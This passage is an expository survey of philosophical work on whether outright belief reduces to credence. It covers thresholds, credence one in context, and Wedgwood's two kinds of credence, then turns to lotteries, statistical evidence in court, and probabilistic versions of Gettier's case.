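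Ross and Schroeder justify belief as a kind of habit, a heuristic with the competing aims of reaching good decisions and saving thought. They suggest that a set of beliefs is rational only to the extent that the rules that best balance these aims would permit it. This resembles rule consequentialism, the moral theory that judges acts by whether they follow the most beneficial rules.

This explains why Stella should go on believing that steel is stronger than Styrofoam when someone asks her to bet her life on it for a penny. Dropping the belief and forming it again would waste effort, since she can keep it and override the disposition while she considers the bet. It also explains why people should avoid small sets of inconsistent beliefs. Checking a claim against related beliefs once, before accepting it, takes less effort than checking it every time it comes up. Ross and Schroeder accept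 that these explanations depend on facts about human minds and might not apply to every possible believer.

Weatherson argued that if Stella keeps her belief, she should combine it with her other beliefs and conclude that the penny is free. On the reasoning disposition account, she never draws this conclusion, because she is not using the belief as a premise. A drawback of this answer is that Stella's belief has no influence on the decision that depends most on whether it is true.

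Someone who treats a claim as true may not believe it but only accept it, in the philosopher Michael Bratman's sense. In Wedgwood's example, someone planning a household budget assumes that roof repairs will cost at least $25,000, while being almost certain that they will cost less. Williamson mentions engineers who rely on Newtonian mechanics, which they know to be strictly false, because it is simple and accurate enough for their purposes. If Newton's theory turned out to be true, they could not claim to have known it. These people adopt their assumptions deliberately, for a particular purpose. Renzo, by contrast, never chose to make his assumption about the scanner, and he would be surprised to learn that it was false.

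### Quirin's quirk

Ross and Schroeder use an invented character, Quirin, to argue against identifying the disposition to treat a claim as true with a high credence in it, as a reductionist might. When Quirin's credence in a claim is between 0.99 and 0.999999, he is disposed to treat it as true. When his credence is higher than that but still below 1, he is disposed to treat the claim only as extremely probable.

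1. Suppose Quirin has a credence of 0.995 in some claim and believes it.
2. If belief is credence above a threshold, his threshold for this claim is no higher than 0.995.
3. He would therefore also believe the claim if his credence in it rose to 0.9999999.
4. But he would then have no disposition to treat it as true.
5. So if belief is credence above a threshold, a person can believe a claim without having any disposition to treat it as true.

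They extend the argument to every combination of credences and preferences. If the combination allows a credence below 1, someone could have that combination and still always allow for the possibility that the claim is false. If it requires a credence of 1, the person will treat the claim as true whatever is at stake, so the disposition to treat it as true is not defeasible.

A reductionist can reply that belief is whatever state normally makes people take a claim for granted, and that in humans this state is high credence. A heart is an organ for pumping blood, but a diseased heart that fails to pump is still a heart. Similarly, on this reply, Quirin's credence of 0.9999999 is a belief that does not work properly.

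But ordinary people can be like Quirin. A nervous passenger may know a flight is extremely unlikely to crash and still think about crashing all the way to the airport. The same passenger may take it for granted that the taxi will get there safely, despite knowing the drive is more dangerous than the flight. The passenger is more confident of the flight's safety but takes only the taxi's safety for granted. This counts against any view on which believing is just being confident enough, unless the passenger believes the flight will be safe in some sense unconnected to taking its safety for granted.

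The extended argument is weaker where it deals with credence 1. It assumes that a person who has credence 1 in a claim keeps that credence in every situation, and some reductionists deny this.

### Two jobs

Clarke and Staffel (2022), in *Are Credences Different from Beliefs?*, debate whether taking a claim for granted and finding it likely involve one kind of mental state or two. Julia Staffel argues for two. In one example, a person whose partner has promised to bring home Indian food infers that there is no need to shop or cook, which leaves an extra hour for writing. The person is not certain about dinner, since the restaurant might be closed. But someone treating a claim as true is not, at that moment, treating it as uncertain. Staffel concludes that different mental states must be responsible for these two ways of thinking.

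Some simple reasoning is also much easier with beliefs than with credences. Suppose someone believes that Ann or Ben will come to dinner, and then comes to believe that Ann will not. They can conclude that Ben will. Williamson points out that nothing quite like this is possible with credences. If the person has a credence of 0.8 in each premise, their credence that Ben will come could be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.8. The exact figure depends on how probable it is that both guests will come, which can't be worked out from the credences in the premises.

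Richard Holton goes further, claiming that people do not form credences at all, because keeping track of them would be beyond human abilities. On Holton's view, a person who is unsure whether Ben will come treats both possibilities as live, without assigning a number to either. If Holton is right, belief cannot reduce to credence, because people have no credences.

Williamson has similar doubts. Asking someone to accept or reject a long series of strange bets may make them construct an answer rather than reveal a credence they already had. An experimenter could check this by changing the order of the bets and seeing whether the results stay roughly the same. Williamson also notes that a racegoer can think number 7 has the best chance and yet have no confidence that it will win, so everyday confidence may not be credence. None of this rules out unconscious probability calculations in perception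 or in controlling movement, where the range of possibilities is small.

Holton's claim seems too strong if it means that people only sort possibilities into live and not live. Someone who treats both rain and sunshine as live possibilities may still think rain much more likely, and pack for rain. But the claim does raise some difficulty for reductionists whose view requires precise credences. If a person's confidence in rain is only roughly "fairly high", there may be no fact about whether it is above 0.95.

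### Belief as credence 1 for the occasion

Roger Clarke accepts that believing a claim means taking it for granted, but he thinks that taking a claim for granted is a kind of credence. Clarke's *Belief Is Credence One (In Context)* argues that outright belief is belief to degree 1 and that degrees of belief vary with context. Daniel Greco has defended a similar view. While Renzo is choosing a train, his credence that the scanner will work is 1. If a friend then asks him how reliable ticket scanners are, his credence may drop to 0.9999, even though his evidence hasn't changed. On this view, certainty requires more than a credence of 1 on one occasion because, as Staffel explains, a person who is certain of a claim treats it as true in every situation.

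The view has an advantage over thresholds below 1 because it preserves closure under conjunction. If two claims each have probability 1, so does their conjunction. It also avoids the second half of Ross and Schroeder's extended argument, since a person can lose a credence of 1 when the stakes change. It gives a natural description of the nervous passenger, who on the way to the airport has credence 1 that the taxi will arrive safely but slightly less than 1 that the plane will.

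Clarke also argues from history that belief is the highest degree of credence. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti introduced credence in the 1920s and 1930s as a generalization of belief, by loosening the connection between belief and action. Clarke compares this to an imaginary country, Freedonia, that introduces "matrimony", a legal relationship that comes in degrees. Partners share their income in proportion to their degree of matrimony, and traditional marriage survives as the highest degree. Clarke thinks belief is related to credence in the same way. Ramsey did not mean credence to be a feeling of confidence, and observed that "no one feels strongly about things he takes for granted".

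The history of how philosophers came to use the word "credence" gives a reason to call credences degrees of belief, but it does not show that human minds work this way. Staffel agrees that if we represent people's attitudes with numbers from 0 to 1, we should represent outright belief as a credence of 1 in a context, but still holds that the numbers represent two kinds of mental state. Clarke replies that the theory can have two concepts even if the mind has only one kind of state.

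### The cost of keeping credences coherent

If people take claims for granted to save thought, adjusting their other credences must take less thought than they save. In one of Staffel's examples, someone wonders whether it will rain during a tennis match but has forgotten where the match is.

| Location | Probability of location | Probability of rain there |
|---|---|---|
| New York | 0.48 | 0.7 |
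| Boston | 0.48 | 0.9 |
| Los Angeles | 0.04 | 0.1 |

The probability of rain is 0.48 × 0.7 + 0.48 × 0.9 + 0.04 × 0.1 = 0.772. If the person takes it for granted that the match is in New York or Boston, they are supposed to ignore Los Angeles, but a credence of 0.772 in rain still allows for it. To be consistent, they should give New York and Boston a probability of 0.5 each, which makes the probability of rain 0.8.

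This is conditionalization, except that the person has only assumed, not learned, that the match is not in Los Angeles. Staffel calls it pseudo-conditionalization. It is easy with three cities, but to apply it generally a person would have to adjust every relevant credence each time they took something for granted, then restore them all afterwards. Psychological studies suggest that people at best approximate conditionalization even when they learn something new. Staffel also does not think people should aim for pseudo-conditionalization as an ideal, because a rule for using beliefs cannot be correct if following it would remove the benefit of having them.

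Clarke finds this objection persuasive against requiring people to follow the rule exactly. But Clarke's theory concerns what belief is, not when it is rational, and does not require credences to obey the laws of probability. Perhaps people should only approximate the result. Staffel leaves open how people manage the change, and suggests that people with limited minds may have to tolerate some incoherence. Dualists face the same problem, because they too must explain what happens to someone's credence in rain when that person starts to ignore Los Angeles.

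### Extreme bets and unequal beliefs

The best-known objection to identifying belief with credence 1 concerns extreme bets. Suppose someone offers you a bet in which you win $1 if Dublin is the capital of Ireland and are tortured to death if it is not. If your credence that it is the capital is 1, the torture has a probability of 0, so the bet is worth $1 and you should take it. Clarke answers that the offer puts you in a new context, in which your credence is below 1.

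But it is hard to see what would make your credence fall. With a credence of 1, you would calculate that the bet is a good one, so that credence gives you no reason to reconsider. Wedgwood argues that some other belief about Dublin, one that already allows for a mistake, must guide the change.

A related problem arises when a belief turns out to be false. *What I Disbelieve* (2026) notes that no Bayesian model can revise a claim that has a probability of 1. If the partner in Staffel's example comes home without food, the person learns something they had given a probability of 0, and conditionalizing on it would require dividing by 0. Clarke can say that the person returns to a context in which the probability of dinner was, for example, 0.97, and conditionalizes from there. But this also seems to require the person to have kept some record of the 0.97.

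People are also naturally more confident of some beliefs than of others. In Wedgwood's example, someone believes both that 1 + 1 = 2 and that Dushanbe is the capital of Tajikistan, but is more confident of the arithmetic. If both credences are 1, they don't reflect this difference. A defender of context-dependence can say that the person would still treat the arithmetic as true in more situations, including some where a mistake about Dushanbe would have very serious consequences. That explains why one belief is more robust than the other. *Belief, Certainty and Vagueness* objects that if belief is certainty, people have almost no beliefs, and rejects Clarke's appeal to context to avoid this result.

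### Wedgwood's two kinds of credence

Wedgwood's solution is that people have two sets of credences. *Theoretical* credences reflect how much justification a person has for each claim. The person bases decisions on *practical* credences, which can change from one decision to another. To believe a claim outright is to be stably disposed to have a practical credence of 1 in it, for at least all normal practical purposes.

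On this account, you can believe that Dublin is the capital of Ireland and still refuse to risk torture to win a dollar if you're right. Such a bet falls outside normal practical purposes, so your practical credence may drop below 1 without your losing the belief. Your theoretical credence was already below 1 and can guide the change. Your theoretical credence can also be lower that Dushanbe is the capital of Tajikistan than that 1 + 1 = 2, even though you believe both.

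Wedgwood thinks the distinction also removes an incoherence in dualism. Suppose a customer has a credence of 0.9 that the bank is open. The probability that a clerk will see them before lunch is 0.99 if it is open and 0 if it is shut. Their credence that a clerk will see them by then should be 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891. But if they also believe that the bank is open, and so treat this as certain, it should be 0.99. With two sets of credences, the theoretical credence can be 0.891 and the practical one 0.99. A dualist could also avoid the incoherence by saying that the customer never uses both the belief and the credence in the same piece of reasoning.

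Wedgwood proposes a rule for choosing practical credences. Each practical credence in a claim has a penalty that depends on its distance from the claim's truth value, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. A rational person chooses the practical credence with the lowest expected penalty, given their theoretical credences. The stakes determine how the penalty grows with distance.

- If the penalty is the square of the distance, the best practical credence is also 0.9.
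- If it is the cube, the best practical credence is 0.75, which is more cautious.
- If it is the distance to the power of 1.1, the best practical credence is about 0.9999999997.

Wedgwood suggests that most practical situations call for a penalty like the last of these. But with any power greater than 1, the best practical credence reaches 1 only if the theoretical credence is already 1. A gap of less than one in three billion will not affect anyone's choice of train, but a possibility that improbable still needs a column in the table.

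Other penalties avoid this difficulty. If the penalty is the distance plus its square, a practical credence of 1 is best for anyone whose theoretical credence is at least 0.75. The rule is then a threshold on theoretical credence that moves with the stakes. Unlike the moving thresholds of pragmatic credal reductivism, it specifies when a person *should* take a claim for granted. Taking the claim for granted is a further state, which a person may or may not be in at any level of theoretical credence.

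### Certainty, loosely speaking

Sarah Moss holds that to believe something is, loosely speaking, to be certain of it. People speak loosely in the same way when they say "It's three o'clock" at two minutes past, and nobody objects unless two minutes matter. Someone with a credence of 0.99 that the bank is open can count as believing it in an ordinary conversation, because the difference between 0.99 and certainty is too small to matter. If a house depends on the bank being open, the difference does matter, and we can no longer acceptably describe the person as believing it.

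This explains why belief seems to require certainty when people are strict but not at other times. It also fits how beliefs seem closed under conjunction in casual talk, even though small risks of error add up. A person can say that it is three o'clock and that the train takes an hour, and conclude that it will arrive at four, while knowing that both figures are approximate.

However, loose speech mainly explains how people *describe* believers, and a speaker may round off differently from the believer. Renzo ignores the scanner whether or not anyone is talking about him. An engineer who cares about a failure rate of one in ten thousand might refuse to say that Renzo is certain the scanner will work, but Renzo would still be using a table with two columns. A full account of belief also has to explain his own rounding.

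### The endless coin tosses

Williamson argues that even a credence of 1 can fall short of belief. Indira knows that someone will toss a fair coin infinitely many times. The probability of no tails in the first ten tosses is 1/1,024, and in the first twenty it is less than one in a million. For the whole sequence, it is lower than every positive number, so it is 0. Indira therefore has a credence of 1 that tails will come up at least once, and she bets accordingly. But she cautiously avoids forming a belief about whether it will, and the coin in fact lands heads every time.

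Indira does not seem to have been wrong about anything. She believed that the chance of at least one tail was 1, and it was. If her credence of 1 had amounted to a belief that at least one tail would come up, she would have been wrong.

Indira also could not have ruled out everything to which she gave a probability of 0. Every infinite sequence of heads and tails has a probability of 0, just as all heads does. If she had ruled out every one of them, she would have ruled out every way the tosses could go, while knowing that one of them would happen. So she must be able to give a possibility a probability of 0 without ruling it out.

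The example is remote from ordinary life, and a defender of credence-1 views could limit them to decisions with finitely many possibilities. A person can then give every live possibility a positive probability, so that only possibilities that are ruled out have probability 0. But restricting the view to people with finite minds, as Wedgwood does, would not exclude Indira, who could have only a few thoughts about the coin, such as whether tails will ever come up and what the chance is. Since she bets as if tails were sure to come up, her practical credence also seems to be 1.

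Another reply is that belief requires both a credence of 1 and treating the alternatives as ruled out. This gives the right result in Indira's case, but the second condition is what dualists think belief adds to credence.

### A separate state, or a way of handling credences

Jackson (2019), in *Belief and Credence*, gives three reasons for thinking that belief is more than high credence. Beliefs simplify reasoning, let a person take a stand on how the world is, and support attitudes such as praise and blame. Someone who is 0.95 confident that a flatmate broke a vase can suspect the flatmate, but blaming them seems to require believing outright that they did it.

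Wedgwood uses history to argue against the opposite reduction, which treats credence as belief about probability. Nobody measured probabilities precisely until the seventeenth century, so Plato and Aristotle had no beliefs of the form "this has a probability of 0.9". But they were surely more confident of some things than of others.

The need to save thought is the weakest of these reasons for dualism. Imagine a person who has only credences and ignores any possibility with a probability below 1 in 1,000, unless a mistake would be very serious. This person could choose a train as quickly as Renzo, because comparing a credence with a threshold takes much less effort than the calculations the rule avoids. People can compute only so much, so they must ignore some possibilities, but it doesn't follow that they need a second attitude besides credence to do so.

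Ross and Schroeder compare belief with intention. Bratman argued that people with limited minds need to settle on plans in advance because they can't recalculate the best act at every moment, and that no combination of beliefs and desires can serve as such a plan. The comparison helps dualists most if beliefs persist as plans do. A customer may remember that the bank closes at five without remembering how likely this seemed when they first heard it. If people often remember a conclusion without its credence, a rule for handling credences would have no credence to apply to in those cases.

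Whether people have both outright beliefs and credences is a question for psychology. Jonathan Weisberg has surveyed research in cognitive psychology and concludes that they do, and that neither is more basic than the other. Clarke replies that some of the studies measured how confident people said they were and others asked for explicit judgments of probability, neither of which is the same as credence. Clarke also thinks the results fit a view on which belief is the highest degree of a single kind of state. The reply has some merit, but it makes credence harder to observe, which weakens the case for treating credence as the basic attitude.

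Cases in which belief doesn't track confidence are better evidence for dualism than the need to save thought. The nervous passenger is more confident about the plane than about the taxi, and Williamson's juror becomes highly confident of guilt while still keeping innocence open. Both cases are evidence against defining belief as confidence above a threshold lower than 1. The view that belief is credence 1 for the occasion can accommodate them, but it then needs something else to record how likely the claim is and to guide the person when the stakes rise. Wedgwood adds a second set of credences for this purpose. A dualist would describe the same person as having a belief and a credence, so much of the remaining disagreement is about whether taking a claim for granted is the highest degree of confidence or a different kind of attitude. Indira's case is a reason to think it is a different kind,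 because she has the highest degree of confidence and still leaves the question open.

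## Lotteries and statistics: high probability without belief or knowledge

Indira's case depends on infinitely many coin tosses, but an ordinary lottery ticket raises a similar problem. Suppose someone holds one of a million tickets in a fair lottery with one winner. The draw has taken place, but the holder has not heard the result. The probability that the ticket has lost is 0.999999, yet many philosophers would say the holder does not know it has lost, even if it has. Now suppose someone reads last night's football score in a newspaper that gets one score in ten thousand wrong. The probability that the printed score is right is only 0.9999, but if it is right, the reader seems to know the score.

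Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, compare two lottery tickets that are equally likely to have lost. The first has a one in a million chance of winning, and its holder has not heard the result. The second began with a chance of about one in a thousand, but its holder has checked the winning numbers in the newspaper and found no match. Allowing for misprints, the chance that it won is now also one in a million. Only the second holder seems to know that the ticket has lost. Enoch and colleagues think that anyone who denies this will be led to scepticism about nearly everything.

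If knowing a true claim only required it to be probable enough, the holder of the first ticket would meet any threshold that the football fan meets. Varying the threshold with the stakes does not help, because the stakes can be equal. If each of them wins $10 for being right and loses $10 for being wrong, the threshold is the same for both, and the probability of the ticket holder's claim is further above it.

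Lotteries are also awkward for the idea that "I know" expresses a decision to rely on a claim. People who buy tickets still plan their spending as if they won't win. They rely on losing even with their savings at stake, so on the risk-management view they should be willing to say they know they will lose, but most are not. John Hawthorne, who wrote a book on knowledge and lotteries, cites "Hey, you never know," the motto of the New York State lottery.

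Hawthorne also pointed out that the problem is hard to confine to lotteries. Someone might say they know they won't be able to afford a safari next year. If that is true, they are not about to win a large lottery prize. So either people know less about their own futures than they think, or they can know that they won't win, or they can know something without being able to know what obviously follows from it.

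### The stolen phone

A reductionist about belief could accept all this, since nearly everyone agrees that knowledge requires more than belief. But Buchak argues in *Belief, Credence, and Norms* that high probability is sometimes not enough even for rational belief.

You leave a seminar room to get a drink, and when you come back your phone is gone. Only Jake and Barbara were in the room. You hardly know either of them, but you know that men are ten times more likely than women to steal phones, so your credence that Jake did it should be 10/11, or about 0.91. If you had to bet on one of them, you should bet on Jake, but Buchak thinks you should not believe that he took it. If you accused him, he could fairly object that you only know something about men in general.

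In another version, men and women are equally likely to steal, but a witness who is right 90 per cent of the time says she saw Jake take the phone. Your credence should now be 0.9, slightly lower than before, yet it seems reasonable to believe that Jake is the thief. The stakes are the same in both versions. A threshold of 0.9 or lower would let you believe this in both versions, and a higher one would rule it out even with the witness, so no threshold gives the right result. Lockeans often escape the lottery paradox by giving up closure under conjunction, but Silva notes in *The Lockean Thesis* that this does not solve the problem of statistical evidence, which arises here without combining any beliefs.

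Buchak's claim is about what a reasonable person would believe, so it directly challenges the Lockean thesis. But if a reasonable person could have a credence of 0.91 without believing and a credence of 0.9 while believing, at the same stakes, then belief itself is not credence above a threshold either. Buchak sets aside the view that belief is credence 1. Someone who holds that view could say that you treat Jake's guilt as certain after hearing the witness but not after hearing the statistic, though they would still have to explain why.

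A person can even lose a belief as she becomes more confident that it is true. In another of Buchak's examples, Kelly is on a game show and thinks that a contestant who hates her will choose the winner. Her credence that she won't win is 0.95, and she believes that she won't. Then she learns that a fair lottery with 100 tickets will determine the winner. Her credence rises to 0.99, but she now believes only that she will almost certainly not win.

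Buchak argues that belief matters here because blame depends on it. People blame someone in proportion to how badly the person behaved, not to how confident they are that the person did it. With invented numbers, suppose that stealing a chocolate bar has a badness of 1 and stealing from a hungry orphan has a badness of 100. If your credence is 0.99 that Ann stole the chocolate and 0.2 that Ben robbed the orphan, the expected badness is 0.99 for Ann and 20 for Ben. But you should be mildly indignant with Ann and not blame Ben at all. On Buchak's account, you first form a belief about whether someone did something, and then consider how bad it was.

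Someone who wants to use only credences can reply that blaming is an act like any other, worth doing when the credence is above L / (L + G), where L is the harm of blaming an innocent person. That explains why you shouldn't blame Ben, but not why the two versions of the phone case differ. They could add that blaming an innocent man because of his sex is worse than blaming him because a witness made a mistake. Buchak answers that a high enough probability could outweigh this extra harm, whereas blaming someone on statistics alone is wrong even if 99.9 per cent of people like them steal. This is persuasive at 99.9 per cent, but it is less obvious that no probability would be enough.

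### Statistical evidence in court

Lawyers have a standard example of the same problem. A thousand people attend a stadium event, but only ten of them bought tickets. The organizers sue one of the thousand, John, for gatecrashing. The probability that he did not pay is 0.99. A civil court is supposed to find for the plaintiff if the claim is more likely to be true than false, so by that standard John should lose. But if this evidence were enough, the organizers could win against all thousand people, including the ten who paid. A court would accept a videotape of John climbing the fence, even if such tapes misidentified one person in a hundred.

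In a real case from Massachusetts in the 1940s, a bus forced Betty Smith to swerve into a parked car and drove away before she could identify it. Only Rapid Transit ran a line on that street, so most of the buses there were its own. Smith sued the company and lost. The appeal judge accepted that the "mathematical chances" perhaps favoured her claim somewhat, but ruled that this "was not enough".

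It is not always clear which evidence is merely statistical. In *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?*, the philosopher Martin Smith mentions a Michigan court that held Hertz liable for damage done by a yellow truck with a Hertz logo. Hertz owned 90 per cent of such trucks. Some writers treat the verdict as based on statistics, but Smith thinks a logo is evidence of ownership in its own right, whether or not anyone has calculated how reliable it is.

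Legal scholars disagree about whether courts should be suspicious of statistics. *Statistical Evidence* (2022) argues that statistical evidence should be enough by itself, even for a criminal conviction. Enoch and colleagues defend the suspicion, but not on the grounds that verdicts should amount to knowledge. For their own children, they would choose a less scrupulous legal system that convicts fewer innocent people over one that requires knowledge of guilt.

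Their own defence of what courts do is about incentives. If 98 per cent of the people in the stadium are gatecrashers, and courts convict on that basis, John will lose in court whether or not he buys a ticket, so the law gives him no reason to buy one. If this is the best defence, legal practice is weak evidence about belief, because a judge could believe that John was a gatecrasher and still have a good reason not to punish him.

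### Sensitivity to the truth

Incentives cannot explain the difference between the two lottery tickets, so Enoch and colleagues turn to sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if the person would most probably not have held it had it been false. If the second ticket had won, the newspaper would probably have printed its numbers, and the holder would not have believed that it had lost. If the first ticket had won, its holder would still have believed that it had lost, because that belief rested on the odds. Likewise, if Jake hadn't taken the phone, he would still be a man, but the witness would probably not have accused him.

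Some philosophers, including Robert Nozick, hold that knowledge requires sensitivity. Enoch and colleagues claim only that a sensitive belief is better than an insensitive one, other things being equal.

Smith tests the idea with the example of a looted shop. A hundred people walk out carrying televisions, and only one has paid. Joe is one of the hundred, so the probability that he stole his television is 0.99. There is no other evidence against him. Suppose he did steal it, but only because he noticed the looting as he passed. If he had not stolen a television, he would have gone home without one, and there would have been no evidence against him. The belief that he is a thief is therefore sensitive, but it seems no better supported than the belief that John was a gatecrasher.

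A belief can also be reasonable without being sensitive. Suppose a witness correctly says that a Blue Bus Company bus caused an accident, but she has a grudge against the company and would have blamed it anyway. A belief based on her word is not sensitive, yet a court with no reason to doubt her can reasonably accept it. This is less of a problem if sensitivity is required for knowledge rather than for reasonable belief, since we can naturally say that the court was reasonable but did not know. Joe's case is harder to dismiss, because the belief that he is a thief has the sensitivity that statistical evidence was supposed to lack, and it still does not seem to be knowledge.

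### Normic support

Smith's own proposal uses the idea of *normic support*. Evidence gives a claim normic support if, given that evidence, the claim's falsity would need more explanation than its truth. If the newspaper has the wrong lottery numbers, there must be some explanation, such as a misprint, but if the first ticket has won, no special explanation is needed, because some ticket had to win.

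The proposal gives better results for Joe and the witness. Joe could simply be the one person who paid, so the statistics do not give normic support to his guilt, however he got the television. If the witness is wrong about the bus, there must be a reason, such as a lie or a misleading logo, so her testimony gives normic support to her claim whatever her secret motives are. The court can tell this from its evidence, but it could not tell whether the evidence against Joe was sensitive without first deciding whether he was guilty.

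Smith proposes that courts should require normic support before finding against a defendant, and is inclined to require it for justified belief as well. But if a witness could have gone wrong in many different ways, her claim may have normic support and still not be very probable, so courts may need a probability threshold too.

DNA evidence is a hard case for this theory. Suppose the police search a database for DNA from a crime scene and find a match with a man who has no other known connection to the crime. An expert testifies that two people are extremely unlikely to share this profile. If the man is innocent, someone may have contaminated the sample, but he may also share the culprit's profile by chance. Such a coincidence needs no special explanation, so the match does not give normic support to his guilt. Yet courts have convicted people on little more than such a match. Sensitivity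 handles this case better, because if the man did leave the sample, there would have been no match had he stayed away.

Smith leaves open whether to give up the convictions or the theory. Rejecting the convictions would be uncomfortable if a coincidence is much less likely than an ordinary witness's mistake. The theory also depends on judgments about what calls for explanation, and Enoch and colleagues doubt that these are any clearer than the judgments they are meant to explain. Some statistical evidence does have normic support. Silva (2025), in *Legal Standards of Proof*, accepts this but explores how normic support could still solve the legal puzzle.

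### Whether probabilities can express the difference

A reductionist can rely on more than a person's credence in the claim itself. *Knowledge, Evidence, and Naked Statistics* (2023) argues that the question of whether statistical evidence is weak can be put in terms of probability, by asking whether likelihoods (the probabilities of the evidence given different hypotheses) matter too.

The two lottery tickets illustrate this. The odds that the second ticket lost start at 999 to 1. Suppose the newspaper almost always shows no match for a losing ticket, but shows no match for a winning ticket only one time in a thousand. Seeing no match is then about a thousand times likelier if the ticket lost, which raises the odds to about a million to one. The odds that the first ticket lost are about a million to one from the start, but its holder has no evidence that is likelier if it lost than if it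 won.

But likelihoods do not distinguish the two versions of the phone case. Suppose you know that one of two people took the phone, and then learn that the first is a man and the second a woman. That combination is ten times more likely if the first person is the thief than if the second is. Testimony from a witness who is right 90 per cent of the time is only nine times more likely if it is true than if it is false. By this measure, the statistic is slightly better evidence than the witness.

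Another suggestion is that new evidence more easily overturns a credence based on statistics. Buchak uses a pair of bus accidents to show that this isn't always so, and the same calculation works for the phone. Suppose another witness, who is right three times in four, says that Barbara took it. Your credence that Jake took it falls from 0.91 to 0.77 if you relied on the statistic, and from 0.9 to 0.75 if you relied on the first witness.

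Buchak thinks the difference may be causal. Jake's theft could cause a witness to accuse him, or give him a guilty look, but it could not cause him to be a man. Probabilities alone do not generally distinguish causes from correlations. A reductionist could add the person's credences about what would have happened if Jake were innocent. Buchak doubts that a rational person must have such credences, but people who suspect someone of theft usually have views about why a witness spoke up. Belief might still be fixed by all of a person's credences together, but it would not be confidence above a threshold.

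### Blame, assertion and belief

Reductionists can also deny that these cases show anything about belief. You might believe that Jake took your phone but not accuse him because it would be unfair to treat men that way. Smith thinks that believing Joe is a thief because of statistics does him an injustice, even if nobody finds out. But this could be a moral objection to the belief, which a reductionist can accept without giving up the threshold.

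A losing lottery ticket gives nobody grounds for complaint, so the reductionist needs a different explanation for lotteries, perhaps one about assertion. Williamson notes that if someone told you flatly that your ticket had lost, you could reasonably resent learning later that they had relied only on the odds. They could naturally have said "I think it lost", though "think" may express belief only in a weak sense. Each explanation is plausible for its own case, but Enoch and colleagues see the same reluctance to rely on statistics in lotteries and in court. If they are right, a single explanation would be better.

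In *Merely statistical evidence*, Silva (2023) argues that statistical evidence sometimes justifies belief, depending on what things are disposed to do and on their proper functions. If you know only that 99.9 per cent of a factory's light bulbs work, it seems reasonable to believe that the one you have just bought will work. Lighting up is a bulb's function, but making your particular ticket lose is not the function of a fair lottery. This gives the Lockean only limited support, because if the bulb and the ticket can have the same probability and only the belief about the bulb is justified, something other than probability makes the difference.

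### Surveys of lottery judgments

Philosophers often assume that other people share their view of lotteries. Ebert, Smith and Durbach (2018), in *Lottery judgments*, report that two earlier studies by Turri and Friedman largely support this assumption for knowledge. About 90 per cent of participants denied that someone could know from the odds alone that a ticket had lost, but about 80 per cent said that someone could justifiably believe it.

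Ebert and colleagues found a similar pattern in online surveys about Harry, who has missed the announcement of the winning number and believes that his ticket has lost. They also varied the size of the lottery:

| Harry's chance of winning | Said Harry knows he has lost | Said his belief is justified |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 14% | 82% |
| 1 in 10⁸⁰ | 17% | 97% |

The difference was statistically significant for justified belief but not for knowledge. This supports the claim that no probability short of certainty is high enough for knowledge, at least as most people use the word. Justified belief looks more like what a Lockean would predict, since people attribute it more readily as the probability rises. But the kind of evidence also mattered. When the chance of winning was 1 in 14 million, 83 per cent said that Harry's belief was justified if he relied on the odds, compared with 96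 per cent if he had heard the winning numbers on the news.

The philosopher Jonathan Sutton suggested that people call the belief justified because they confuse believing that the ticket has lost with believing that it has *probably* lost. Ebert and colleagues tested this by asking some participants about the "very likely" version first. This made no detectable difference, as 88 per cent of their answers then called the belief that the ticket has lost justified, compared with 90 per cent in the other group.

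These results make lotteries much better evidence against a threshold for knowledge than against a threshold for rational belief. They do not settle whether belief is just high credence, because the researchers told participants that Harry believed his ticket had lost. Participants might not have said he believed it if they had only heard how confident he was.

There is less evidence about cases like Jake's. In a study by Wright and colleagues, also described by Ebert and colleagues, mock jurors in a civil case were unwilling to find a defendant liable when statistics made liability 80 per cent likely, but most were willing at 99.9 per cent. Finding someone liable for damages differs from blaming them for theft, but the result suggests that some of the reluctance to judge people on statistics disappears when the probability is high enough.

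## Whether knowledge can be defined by probability

A philosopher who reduces belief to credence must still say what else knowledge requires. The natural method is to start with high credence and add conditions until only knowledge meets them all.

### From high credence to Gettier's case

Knowledge requires more than a high credence. The belief must also be true, and even a true belief held with high credence could be a lucky guess, like William's about the coin.

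The next step is to require that the person's evidence justify the high credence. This gives a probabilistic version of the definition that Gettier (1963) argued against in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* According to that definition, a person knows a claim exactly when it is true, they believe it, and they are justified in believing it.

In one of Gettier's two cases, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he too has ten coins in his pocket, though he is unaware of this. His conclusion is true and justified, but it is not knowledge.

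The case works equally well with credences. Suppose, for illustration, that the threshold is 0.95 and Smith's evidence supports the following probabilities. The probability that Jones will get the job is 0.98, and if he doesn't, Smith will. The probability that Jones has ten coins is also 0.98, whoever gets the job. Smith may have any number of coins from 0 to 19, each with a probability of 0.05.

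1. The probability that Jones will get the job and has ten coins is 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.9604.
2. The probability that Smith will get the job and has ten coins is 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001.
3. So the probability that the man who will get the job has ten coins is 0.9614.

Smith's credence is above the threshold, his evidence supports it, and the claim is true. Raising the threshold doesn't help unless it is raised to 1, because Smith could have had better evidence about Jones and still been wrong. The problem appears to be that almost all of Smith's 0.9614 credence comes from the possibility that Jones gets the job, which is false, while only 0.001 comes from the possibility that makes his conclusion true.

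### Reliability, causes and safety

A reductionist might also require the person to have used a reliable method, one that usually leads to true beliefs. Reliability is at least a kind of probability, although it describes the method, not anyone's credence. But Smith may meet this requirement too, since company presidents are usually right about whom they will hire.

In the 1960s, Alvin Goldman suggested that the fact a person knows must be causally connected to their belief in it. Smith's belief fails this condition because the coins in his own pocket had nothing to do with it. But a definition with this condition does not reduce knowledge to probability, since probabilities alone do not determine what causes what. The condition also seems too weak. Suppose a driver looks at a real barn in an area full of barn fronts with nothing behind them. The barn causes the driver's belief that it is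 a barn, but many philosophers deny that the driver knows this.

The driver could easily have been looking at one of the fakes. Many philosophers therefore hold that knowledge requires *safety*. In *Knowledge and Objective Chance*, Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio say roughly that a person knows a claim only if they do not believe it falsely in any close possibility. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge*, safety has an advantage over sensitivity because it preserves closure while allowing that people can know radical sceptical hypotheses are false.

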